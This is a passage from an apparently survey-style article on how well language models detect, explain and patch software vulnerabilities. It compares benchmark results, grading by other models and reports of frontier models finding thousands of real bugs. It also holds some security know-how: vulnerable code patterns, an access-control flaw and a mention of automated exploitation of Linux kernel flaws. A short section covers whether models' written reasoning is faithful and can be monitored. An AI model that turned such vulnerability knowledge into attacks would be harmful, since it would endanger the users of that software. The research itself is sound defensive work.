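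One of VulInstruct's rules came from a messaging library that accepted a server's security certificate without checking that it belonged to the right server. The rule requires such code to verify the server's name. VulInstruct retrieved it while examining e2guardian, an unrelated program, and found that the same check was missing. VulInstruct looks for code with a similar role and purpose, so it can connect bugs whose code has less in common than those found by BugStone, which searches for uses of a particular function.

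Zhu and colleagues tested the system on more than 400 pairs from PrimeVul, using only rules from earlier vulnerabilities. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if GPT-5 judged that it had also explained the cause correctly. The researchers checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 82% of them.

| Method | Model | Recall | F1 | Correct pairs | Net score (correct minus reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
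| Step-by-step prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| GPTLens (an auditor and a critic) | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0% | 33.9% | 13.0% | 2.7 |
| VulTrial (a mock trial), fine-tuned | GPT-4o | 20.8% | 30.9% | 12.3% | 6.9 |
| VulInstruct | DeepSeek-V3 | 37.7% | 45.0% | 17.2% | 7.4 |
| VulInstruct without rules from CVE records | DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4% | 40.4% | 14.2% | 1.0 |
| VulInstruct with the CVE descriptions themselves | DeepSeek-V3 | 29.4% | 36.5% | 11.9% | −0.9 |

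VulInstruct had the highest F1 by a wide margin, but its net score was only half a point above VulTrial's. Much of its extra recall came with more false alarms. Its precision of 55.8% implies that it reported the original flaw in about 30% of the patched functions, compared with about 12% for the step-by-step prompt. The rules helped the model find flaws much more than they helped it recognise fixes.

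The last two rows are the best evidence in the study that a rule is more useful than the cases behind it. Giving the model the original CVE descriptions produced worse results than giving it no CVE material, while turning the descriptions into rules improved every measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the descriptions contain too many case-specific details, and that a general rule removes them.

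Another of their experiments, on a sample of 100 pairs, complicates this. They raised the relevance score that material needed to reach the model. Raising it for the general rules barely changed F1 (37.5% to 37.2%), but raising it for the detailed analyses of past flaws lowered F1 to 27.5%. The default settings scored 37.5% in one part of the experiment and 39.5% in another, so small changes mean little, but a ten-point drop is harder to dismiss. A worked explanation of how code broke a rule may therefore help more than a one-sentence statement of the rule.

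### Common and rare classes

Rules from past fixes should help least where there are few past fixes. Zhu and colleagues split the 62 CWE types in their test by frequency into a common half and a rare half. VulInstruct found and correctly explained 38.4% of the flaws in the common half and 28.8% in the rare half. GPTLens, which has no store of past rules, did so for 25.8% and 24.9%.

The advantage over GPTLens was about 13 points on common classes but only four on rare ones. The rare half contained 8.3% of the vulnerable functions, or about 35, so four points amount to one or two functions. This sample is too small to establish the progress on rare classes that Zhu and colleagues see in these figures. The figures also don't show what happens with a held-out class, because a class that is rare in the test may still appear among the past fixes.

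The rules helped other models too. DeepSeek-R1's net score rose from 4.4 to 13.7. The researchers reviewed its answers and found that it had correctly identified 33 more flaws and raised 11 more false alarms. In most of those false alarms, the model had found the flaw in the old version but didn't recognise that the patch had fixed it. Even with a relevant rule, it had particular trouble when the fix depended on specialised knowledge, such as how a certain image decoder works.

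### A class name, an example or a pattern

The name of a bug class is a much less precise hint than a rule. "Use-after-free" describes what goes wrong, but not which part of the program must keep the memory allocated, or for how long. That may be why naming the class had so little effect in Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel tests.

*VulKey* directly compares class names, concrete examples and abstract patterns, but for repairing flaws rather than detecting them. Its two main models were first trained on past fixes, then tested on 435 flaws from PrimeVul. A flaw counted as repaired if at least one of the model's attempts, normally 100, matched the developers' fix, ignoring spacing and comments.

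| Added to the vulnerable code | StarCoderBase-15B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% | 23.2% |
| Name of the class | 23.6% | 22.5% |
| Random fixes from the same class | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Similar fixes from the same class | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Abstract repair patterns | 31.5% | not given |

Adding the class name made almost no difference, and adding concrete fixes made the models perform worse. The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant details in the examples, such as a project's own variable names. The models had also trained without examples in their input, so long examples may have lowered their performance because they were unfamiliar input. The models hadn't trained with patterns in their input either, but the patterns were much shorter.

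Each pattern combines the CWE type, a kind of edit, and a short piece of code showing the essential part of the fix. One pattern for a use-after-free is to insert a call to `get_net`, which counts another user of an object. Another uses the same kind of edit with `mutex_lock`, which makes other threads wait. The first resembles the counter that fixed CVE-2024-41010. These patterns are more general than a complete fix, but their code makes them more specific than a rule such as "keep the object until its last user has finished".

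Choosing the right pattern was difficult. A smaller model suggested ten patterns for each flaw, and reviewers checked its suggestions for 100 flaws. Its top suggestion included the right piece of code in 19% of cases, and at least one of the ten did in 58%. Supplying ten different patterns also makes the repair model try a wider variety of repairs, which could account for some of the improvement.

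Requiring an exact match also misses good repairs that differ from the developers' own. When three reviewers looked for repairs with the same effect as the official fix, they found one for 43.2% of the flaws when the model was given patterns and 36.5% when it was not. The advantage was similar under this fairer measure. But the model was always told which lines were faulty and which class the flaw belonged to, information that a detector does not have.

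## Are correct verdicts reached for the correct reasons?

A model can flag a faulty function and still misidentify the fault. In an example from *Beyond True or False*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined C code that turns the details of a network connection into text. A call to the copying function `strncpy` could read beyond the memory it was meant to copy. Claude correctly called the code vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would probably rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the flaw in place.

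If a model correctly flags new code as buggy but for an unrelated reason, it hasn't recognised the bug class, so its verdict isn't evidence of generalisation.

### Comparing explanations with the known cause

Grading an explanation requires a reliable account of what was wrong with the code. For *Beyond True or False*, GPT-5 drafted these accounts from the CVE description, the fix and the developers' discussions, and human experts verified the ones used in the test. The test used the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for 114 CVEs, giving 228 samples. Ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged each sample twice, once without a hint and once with the bug class named in the prompt. This produced 4,560 answers, each with a verdict and a stated root cause.

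GPT-5 then marked whether each stated cause matched the expert-verified one. An explanation could match even if it used different wording or took a different route to the same cause. It was a mismatch if it blamed the wrong variable or function, or was too generic to be tied to the code. Experts reviewed 400 of these grades and found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches, so GPT-5 was slightly too harsh.

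Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong reason. The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it. If GPT-5's errors were as common among correct verdicts as in the reviewed sample, the true overall share would be about 29%.

That figure covers both vulnerable and patched code. When only correct alarms are counted, some models named the wrong cause much more often. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct alarms were for the wrong reason.

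Across all models and both prompts, 52.5% of verdicts were correct, barely better than chance. Without the hint, Grok 4 judged 128 of the 228 samples correctly but gave the wrong reason for 39 of those. Every model gave matching explanations for both versions in fewer than 30% of the pairs.

Naming the class helped most with null pointer errors, where the share of all answers with a wrong cause fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For the other four common classes, all of them buffer errors or integer overflows, the share fell by at most six percentage points and stayed above 55%.

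### The same flaw in rewritten code

The researchers also tested whether correct explanations stay correct when the code's appearance changes. They took 100 programs from the artificial Juliet suite, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied 26 kinds of change that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They did not alter the lines that caused each flaw.

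The scores below are F1 with two changes. A flagged flaw counts as found only if the model states the right cause, and a false alarm on safe code isn't counted against the model if its explanation shows that it understood why the original flaw is absent.

| Model | No hint: original | No hint: rewritten | Class named: original | Class named: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
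| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Average of all ten | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

Without a hint naming the bug class, rewriting the code halved the average score. With the hint, the average fell by 14.5 points. A model that had worked out each flaw from what the code does should have lost much less, although the rewritten programs may be harder to follow. The paper doesn't make clear whether the giveaway names and comments had already been removed from the programs used for the original scores. If they hadn't, losing those clues would account for part of the drop.

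Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve. It recognised that the changes had been inserted, and the researchers suspect that its training had prepared it for such tests. But its precision fell from 51% to 46% while its recall rose from 52% to 79%, so it was also flagging more code.

### Where the explanations went wrong

Experts sorted the faulty explanations in their sample into 12 types, and GPT-5 then used the same types to sort all 2,846 mismatches. In every model, most errors came from misreading the code or from faulty logic, much as in the TrapEval study. A typical logical error was to collect evidence for a flaw but ignore a check in the code that ruled it out. Invented variables and functions were less common. One error often led to another, as when a model misread a branch and then based its argument on that misreading. GPT-5's labels agreed only fairly well with the experts'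 (they overlapped by 0.73 out of 1), so the exact ranking of the types is uncertain.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* examines the individual reasoning steps instead of the final cause. Six models had to fill in a form listing the pointers in the code, the operations on memory and the state of the memory after each operation. Ordinary software then checked most of the form against the code. It found an incorrect state change, such as memory marked as freed when nothing had freed it, in 39% of the forms with correct verdicts and 39% of those with incorrect verdicts.

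This seems to conflict with *Beyond True or False*, where the counts imply that the stated cause matched in 70% of correct verdicts and only 2% of incorrect ones. Some of that link is automatic, because a model that calls vulnerable code safe names no cause. The form also records many small errors that need not affect the verdict.

Luck could also explain the equal error rates. If most correct verdicts are lucky guesses, there is little reason to expect better reasoning behind them than behind incorrect ones. In a preliminary audit of 64 vulnerable-patched pairs of use-after-free bugs, four models were right 46% to 60% of the time, and they named the correct bug class for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

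### Training a model to connect its steps

*Beyond True or False* proposes DAGVul, a training method that makes a model write its analysis as numbered steps, each citing the earlier steps it depends on. The analysis starts from facts in the code, and every line of argument must end in either a confirmed flaw or a reason the code is safe. The model first imitates 8,157 such analyses. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for finishing every line of argument and for reaching a conclusion that matches the known cause.

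The researchers tested the method on 114 functions, half of them vulnerable. The percentages they report for Qwen3-8B, without a hint, imply these counts:

| Method | Flaws correctly explained, out of 57 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt, no training | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Ordinary steps, reinforcement learning | 36 | 31 | 58.1% |
| Connected steps, no training | 32 | 17 | 60.4% |
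| Connected steps, imitation only | 32 | 12 | 63.4% |
| Connected steps, full DAGVul training | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

F1 rose by only five points over the ordinary prompt, which understates the improvement. The trained model explained 11 fewer flaws but raised 30 fewer false alarms, so it was much better at telling vulnerable code from patched code. The connected-steps format accounts for part of this improvement, because asking the untrained model to use it roughly halved the false alarms. The format also accounts for the lost recall.

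All nine bug classes in this test were also in the training data, so the result shows better reasoning about familiar classes but doesn't measure reasoning about held-out ones. In an exploratory run on the same task, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 78.5% and 81.4% without DAGVul training. They could look up other code in the project, so their scores suggest that some faulty explanations come from missing context.

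### More context, but not always better reasons

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) used 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from Python projects to test the effect of context. In their system, one model generates a hypothesis about what might be wrong and a request for evidence, and a smaller model searches the project for that evidence. GPT-4.1 compared each explanation of a correctly flagged flaw with the CVE description and the fix.

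| Model | Code available | Flaws flagged, out of 100 | Flagged for the right reason | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole project | 80 | 36 | 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| GLM-4.7 | Whole project | 59 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | Whole project | 53 | 36 | 30 |

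Access to the project helped every model, but it improved verdicts more than explanations. With access, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 41 more flaws but correctly explained only 13 more. Sun and Meng call a correct alarm with a wrong reason a "lucky hit". Lucky hits made up 26% to 55% of correct alarms across the six rows.

Longer searches did not fix this. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 37% more text on the flaws it missed than on those it found. Hard cases probably need longer searches, but in many of them the model still couldn't work out what the evidence meant.

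### Dangerous operations and missing safeguards

Results in *DREA* also differed widely by bug class. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both versions correctly in 9 of 13 pairs (69%) for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a web page, and in 5 of 7 (71%) for code injection. On improper access control, the three models scored between 0% and 20%, probably at most 1 of 5 pairs. With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, but *VULPO* found the same weakness in access control.

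When the models' reasoning failed, they often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the real flaw was. That explanation is at least close to correct for an injection flaw, where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, but it is wrong when the program should have refused the request altogether.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two functions from an invoice website. One inserts a customer's search text directly into a database command, so the customer can change the command itself. This is wrong in any application, so a rule learned from one program holds in the next. The other function returns any invoice a logged-in customer requests by number. This is a flaw only because invoices on this site belong to particular accounts. The same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices.

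Examples therefore help little with detecting missing safeguards of this kind. Two nearly identical functions could have opposite labels, and nothing inside either function would explain the difference. A model would need to learn to check who owns the data, and it would have to work that out separately for each new application.

It is also hard to establish that a safeguard is missing, because it may be anywhere in the program. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, models flagged 75% of the functions that failed to release a resource, but also 73% of the safe ones. The models saw only part of each program, and when that part contained no release, they tended to assume that the program had none.

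Even a visible check may be the wrong one. Sun and Meng describe CVE-2021-43781, a flaw in Python software for managing research records. In simplified form, the fix was:

```diff
- require_permission(identity, "publish")
  draft = find_draft(id)
+ require_permission(identity, "publish", record=draft)
```

The old code checked whether the user could publish in general, but not whether they could publish this draft. A model that had learned to treat permission checks as a sign of safety would classify both versions as safe. The evidence of a problem was in other files, where similar functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts all passed the draft to the check, and the default rule for publishing allowed any user to publish.

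Some missing safeguards are much easier to find, such as the missing checks that BugStone looks for. A given function needs the same check after every call, so the same rule applies wherever the function is called. *Bulkhead* (2026) similarly notes that code patterns work when a flaw keeps a stable form. When it doesn't, a detector can infer the required check from comparable code, as with the other draft functions. For access control, *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) adds that a tool must determine both whether a value is trustworthy and whose data it refers to.

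Duarte and colleagues' own test suggests that models can infer many of these rules if something directs their attention. The test used 30 published access-control flaws in 25 web applications, with a median of 220 routes (addresses that accept requests) per application.

| Method | Flaws found, out of 30 | Found and no longer reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and Semgrep (rule-based scanners) | 0 | 0 |
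| Agent told to audit the whole application | 3 | 3 |
| Same model, directed to each route in turn | 19 | 17 |

For each route, the directed model stated what the code should guarantee and then tried to describe a request that would break that guarantee. The undirected agent was allowed 200 turns but used 59 on average, usually stopping because it judged the job finished. When Duarte and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, the route-by-route search accounted for the higher recall. Stating the guarantees cut the number of reports by a third without losing any known flaws.

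The undirected agent therefore missed many flaws because it didn't look in the right places. But reasoning still limited the directed agent, which had the relevant route in front of it for 8 of the 11 flaws it missed. Another model confirmed only 51% of the directed agent's reports as real problems, so maintainers would have many false alarms to sort through.

### Rare classes explained as common ones

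*VulReaD* reports that detectors tend to name common classes in place of rare ones. It scores their explanations by checking whether they contain the correct CWE number. After ordinary fine-tuning, three small models had macro-F1 scores of only 0.02 to 0.03. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare and common classes count equally. The datasets cover between 140 and 267 CWEs, which makes naming the exact one difficult.

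VulReaD tries to correct this tendency with a knowledge graph that sorts CWEs into 13 broad groups and links them to related code elements. A larger model uses the graph to write a sound explanation and a deliberately flawed one for each function, and a smaller model is trained to favour the sound one. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.30 to 0.36. Without the graph, its score on one dataset fell from 0.30 to 0.05.

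It's unclear how much of this gain comes from better diagnosis. VulReaD also uses the graph during testing, and the graph sometimes returns several candidate CWEs. The researchers acknowledge that the model may then list several and conclude that any could apply. Such an answer could earn credit without a firm diagnosis, depending on how the scoring treats extra CWEs.

It is also odd that the Qwen version's macro-F1 was higher than its micro-F1 (0.34 against 0.23 on one dataset). Micro-F1 pools all the samples and so gives common classes more weight. Taken at face value, this means the trained model did better on rare classes than on common ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

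Even the right CWE number doesn't guarantee that the rest of the explanation describes the code correctly.

### When a model does the grading

Most of these results depend on one language model grading another. Sun and Meng had two security researchers regrade 50 of GPT-4.1's decisions. One agreed with it in 96% of cases and the other in 94%, and they agreed with each other in 92%, so the model was about as consistent as a human grader on this task. However, under the strict grading rules, a model that found a real but undocumented flaw would get no credit for its reasoning, so some correct verdicts counted as lucky may have come from sound analysis of a different flaw.

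Judging whether two descriptions name the same cause is easier than checking an argument against the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* illustrates the harder task with a small program, simplified here:

```c
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (e->refs == 0) {
    free(e);
    log_eviction(e->name);
}
```

The use-after-free is in the last call, which reads `e->name` after the program has freed `e`. The tested model reported a use-after-free but placed it on the second line, because it took the outdated comment to mean that `cache_remove` frees the entry. The model grading the explanation also relied on the comment and missed the mistake.

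The paper reports that free-form grading by a language model missed 87% of the errors that mechanical checks found. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model read ordinary written explanations while the mechanical checks examined completed forms. Some of the errors may have appeared only in the forms.

A cleaner experiment planted errors in the forms, for example by adding or deleting a step. GPT-4.1 detected 10% to 44% of these errors, depending on the bug class, whereas Mistral Large detected at least 94%. The choice of grader can therefore greatly affect how sound the reasoning appears.

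Human grading has produced a much more favourable result. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) manually scored 1,004 explanations from four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of its cases. Full marks for correctness required the right type, location and root cause, so a model could not earn them just by flagging everything.

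But every function in that test was vulnerable, and the models never had to explain why a patched version was safe. The flaws also came from public CVE records, which the models may have seen in training. The result shows that a model can often describe a flaw correctly when one is present, but not that it would avoid reporting a flaw in safe code.

### Does the explanation show how the model decided?

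Even a correct explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could label a function "vulnerable" because it looks familiar, then write a plausible argument for that answer. It could also reach a sound verdict and explain it badly.

One way to test faithfulness is to delete a step from the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models on tasks such as mathematics and judging the tone of reviews. For most models, removing a step usually didn't change the answer, but it changed o4-mini's answer in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks. This suggests that at least some models trained to reason depend on what they write. The experiment did not include vulnerability detection.

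Models may also have relevant information that their explanations leave out. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier studies that looked for such information in models' internal states. For code, Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe similarly often identified the vulnerable version of a function when the model's written verdict did not. A wrong explanation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the relevant information.

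Outsiders have little data for judging how far to trust the newest models' explanations. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure faithfulness in different ways.

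## What do bugs newly found by the strongest models show?

Frontier models of 2026 have found thousands of previously unknown bugs, yet most models in published tests barely beat chance at telling vulnerable code from patched code. This is partly because the newest models are stronger, but the tasks also differ. A discovery system can search a whole project many times, run the code to check possible flaws and report only those it confirms, while a test on vulnerable-patched pairs also counts misses and false alarms.

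### Bugs that nobody had reported

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one run of an automated system on the Linux kernel. Agents searched the code for possible flaws, and later stages validated them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. The run cost $1.2 million and validated 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was unreleased. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them. The other 776 may still be real, so these figures don't give the system's precision.

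OpenAI sells such models, so accounts from code maintainers are a useful check. The maintainer of radare2, a program-analysis tool with over a million lines of code, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner after fixing the bugs from an earlier OpenAI scan. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the maintainer was able to test every report and spotted no false positives.

Other projects had different results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos found one low-severity bug in the download tool curl, along with several false positives. The security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos and two other models across its products and saw a false positive rate of about 30%. The number of bugs found probably depends a lot on how many earlier searches had missed.

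A model can find a new bug without an elaborate system. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a new kernel flaw with OpenAI's o3 model, which had no tools and could not run code. The flaw is a use-after-free in which one thread frees an object that another can still reach, so it looks nothing like the four-line snippet. But Heelan was already auditing that part of the kernel and chose the code that o3 examined.

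### What one new bug proves

A model can't have memorised a report of a bug that nobody had reported. Testing on bugs that really are new therefore protects against contamination better than most benchmarks do. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of OpenAI's Linux flaws were already under public discussion. That leaves about 630 for which the argument clearly holds.

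A new bug may belong to a familiar class and closely resemble instances developers have already patched. A list of discoveries also doesn't show how many instances of the same class the model missed.

A long list of new bugs doesn't prove that a model reasons, because a fuzzer can produce one too. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Google's Big Sleep agent with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, on Chrome's engine. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. Big Sleep also filed more bug reports of all kinds (441 against 316). But before Groß removed duplicates and reports that needed no fix, Fuzzilli had more reports classed as vulnerabilities (178 against 95).

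Groß measured a 25% overlap between the bugs the two tools reported, and estimated an overlap of about 60% from experiments on older vulnerabilities. Some bugs could therefore be found by only one of the tools, and those that only the model can find are better evidence of reasoning than the total number of bugs found.

Finding a flaw also doesn't show that a model fully understands its cause. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious CVEs. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. However, a complete patch is harder to produce than a diagnosis because it must also preserve the program's other behaviour.

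### A frontier model on vulnerable-patched pairs

If model strength explained the whole gap, a frontier model should do very well on the older tests. Walker (2026) tested this for the security company ZeroPath in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*. Walker gave 435 pairs of C functions from PrimeVul to Claude Opus 4.6, which listed any flaws it found in each function. Walker used four versions of the prompt, ran each three times and reported the median results.

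| What the prompt required | Known flaw found | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Correct pairs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of flaws | 27.1% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 13.6% | 11.0 |
| Brief evidence for each flaw | 25.1% | 52.2% | 36.6% | 19.3% | 15.6 |
| Detailed evidence | 27.6% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 20.1% | 16.9 |
| Detailed evidence and review by a second agent | 28.5% | 57.2% | 43.2% | 23.2% | 14.0 |

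The last column shows Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score, which is approximate here because it is calculated from separate medians. The values are close to the 15.8 they measured for Opus 4.8, so a strong model alone does not remove the difficulty with single functions.

The first results column is more encouraging than it looks, because a known flaw counted as found only if Opus described it in the vulnerable version and did not report it again in the patched one. Random labels would get 25% of pairs right but would almost never pass that test. However, PrimeVul's CVEs were public by 2024, so Opus may have remembered some of them. Opus also judged which findings matched the CVEs, although an expert agreed with 51 of the 52 judgments that Walker's team checked.

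The second agent produced the most correct pairs, but it also seems to have raised the share of reversed pairs from about 3% to 9%. It also made the results less consistent. With it, Opus found 160 of the known flaws in at least one of three runs but only 83 in all three, so it missed nearly half of the 160 at least once. The total found in each run barely changed.

ZeroPath sells a system built around language models, so it has a commercial interest in Walker's conclusion that a model needs such a system. The figures also cover only isolated functions.

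### From many suspicions to a list of real bugs

A model with scores like these can still produce an impressive list of discoveries. For example, if a program has 10,000 functions and 100 are vulnerable, a model that finds 28% of the real flaws but also flags 38% of the safe functions would report 28 real flaws and about 3,760 false alarms. A second stage might then run the program to test each report, confirming half of the real flaws and none of the false ones. The published list would contain 14 new bugs and no mistakes, even though the model had missed 72 flaws and over 99% of its initial reports were false alarms.

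The radare2 reports went through a filter of this kind. According to pancake, Anthropic's system builds the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, then runs the program to confirm each finding. This filter helps explain why the reports were so reliable, but it works less well for flaws that cause no visible failure, such as the logic bugs Anthropic studied.

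People also filter findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review the model's findings before maintainers receive them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that reviewers had examined 1,900 of Mythos's findings and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). About 21,000 others had no published accuracy figure. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rate may reflect only the best candidates.

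### Knowing where to look

A model with access to the whole project can see code outside a single function, but it also has far more to search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (April 2026) tested this on two bugs that Mythos had found in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or only the faulty function, with eight runs each time.

The table shows how often four of the models reported the right bug as their main finding and explained much of how it worked. For OpenBSD, the explanation had to name at least two of the three conditions behind the bug. For FreeBSD, it had to identify a rounding step that let data past a size check.

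| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The table slightly understates how well two models did. Opus reached the right FreeBSD function in seven whole-file runs, but only after reporting something else. Gemini identified the nature of the FreeBSD bug in all eight function runs but missed the rounding step.

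Three of the four models could thus explain much of a bug that they almost never found in the whole file. This is consistent with the earlier finding that extra context helps, because the prompt in that study also marked the relevant lines. However, choosing the faulty function for the models is a large hint, and Semgrep did not show them the patched versions. In a similar study by the security company AISLE, small models often failed to recognise patched code as safe. According to Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review*, only GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in all three attempts.

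Semgrep sells a scanner that uses fixed rules to find suspicious code, and it recommends using such a tool to choose what a model examines. Its results support that advice, but they cover only two bugs.

In *Will It Mythos?*, an independent developer (swelljoe, 2026) got similar results with nine bugs that Mythos had found. The developer told each model only which file to examine, but the model could read the rest of the project. The best models found about four of the nine, and bugs that spanned several files were the hardest. Several models could identify each bug when told where it was and what to look for. Most models had only one attempt per bug, and swelljoe warns that the results prove nothing.

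Tests like these also exaggerate Mythos's lead, because the set contains only bugs that Mythos found. A set chosen from another model's discoveries might make Mythos look weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute made a broader, independent comparison and found Mythos and GPT-5.5 comparable, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026).

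### Stronger models and more attempts

Stronger models find more bugs when the method stays the same. In Anthropic's tests on past logic bugs, newer Claude models found far more by code review. OpenAI also reports that stronger models found more of the Linux flaws.

The system around the model can matter as much as the model itself. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a small Qwen model running on a laptop with the right supporting software reported about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 on two applications, though the two may not have found similar numbers of real flaws. More elaborate software doesn't always help, since swelljoe saw no benefit from replacing a simple set of tools with a full coding agent.

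Discovery projects can also make many more attempts than a benchmark allows, so a model can find a bug that it would almost always miss on a single attempt. The OpenBSD bug in Semgrep's test had gone unnoticed for 27 years before Anthropic found it with Mythos Preview, in a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000. If each run had a 1% chance of finding a particular bug, the chance of at least one success would be about 8% in eight runs and more than 99.99% in a thousand. This comparison is rough, because different runs may have examined different files.

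### Misses within one bug class

To find out how much of a class a model misses, researchers need a set of known instances. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* used such a set for insecure direct object references (IDORs), the class that includes the invoice website's flaw. Mythos had a precision of 80.0% but a recall of only 13.9%. Claude Opus 5 had the best recall of any model working without Semgrep's help, at 38.2%, and its precision was 3.5 points lower than Mythos's.

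Mythos was therefore usually right when it reported an IDOR, but it missed about six out of seven, which a list of its correct reports would not show. Semgrep could test Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, so the low recall may come partly from that product. Semgrep also found that changing the surrounding software affected results more than changing the model.

### One shared finding out of 121

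In November 2026, the security company Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source libraries. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false positives and other invalid reports. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by exactly two, and 100 by only one.

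Chance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that the libraries contained 300 such issues and each model had an independent 16% chance of finding any one of them. The expected numbers would be

found by one model: 300 × 3 × 0.16 × 0.84² ≈ 102
found by two models: 300 × 3 × 0.16² × 0.84 ≈ 19
found by all three: 300 × 0.16³ ≈ 1

These are nearly identical to Echo's results. The calculation can't establish that there were really 300 issues, since the models found different numbers of issues and some of the 121 may not be real flaws. But it shows that overlap can be this low when every model misses most of the issues, even if no model specialises in particular kinds of bug.

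The low overlap suggests that the models lacked a general understanding of the relevant bug classes, did not apply it to all the code, or both. If they had understood the classes and checked all the code for them, they should have found most of the instances and agreed much more often. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives an example of incomplete searching. Only Mythos found a flaw that let a malformed archive entry crash a program. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack, so either model might have recognised the flaw if directed to it.

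Echo ran each model only once per library, so some of the disagreement between models may be the run-to-run variation that Walker saw with a single model. *LLM Code Reviews* found a similar benefit from combining models. Adding a second company's model raised the share of known defects found from 33.6% to 57.1%, but the study could not test whether running the same model again would have helped as much. Echo also has a commercial interest in finding that no single model is enough, because it sells software supply-chain security.

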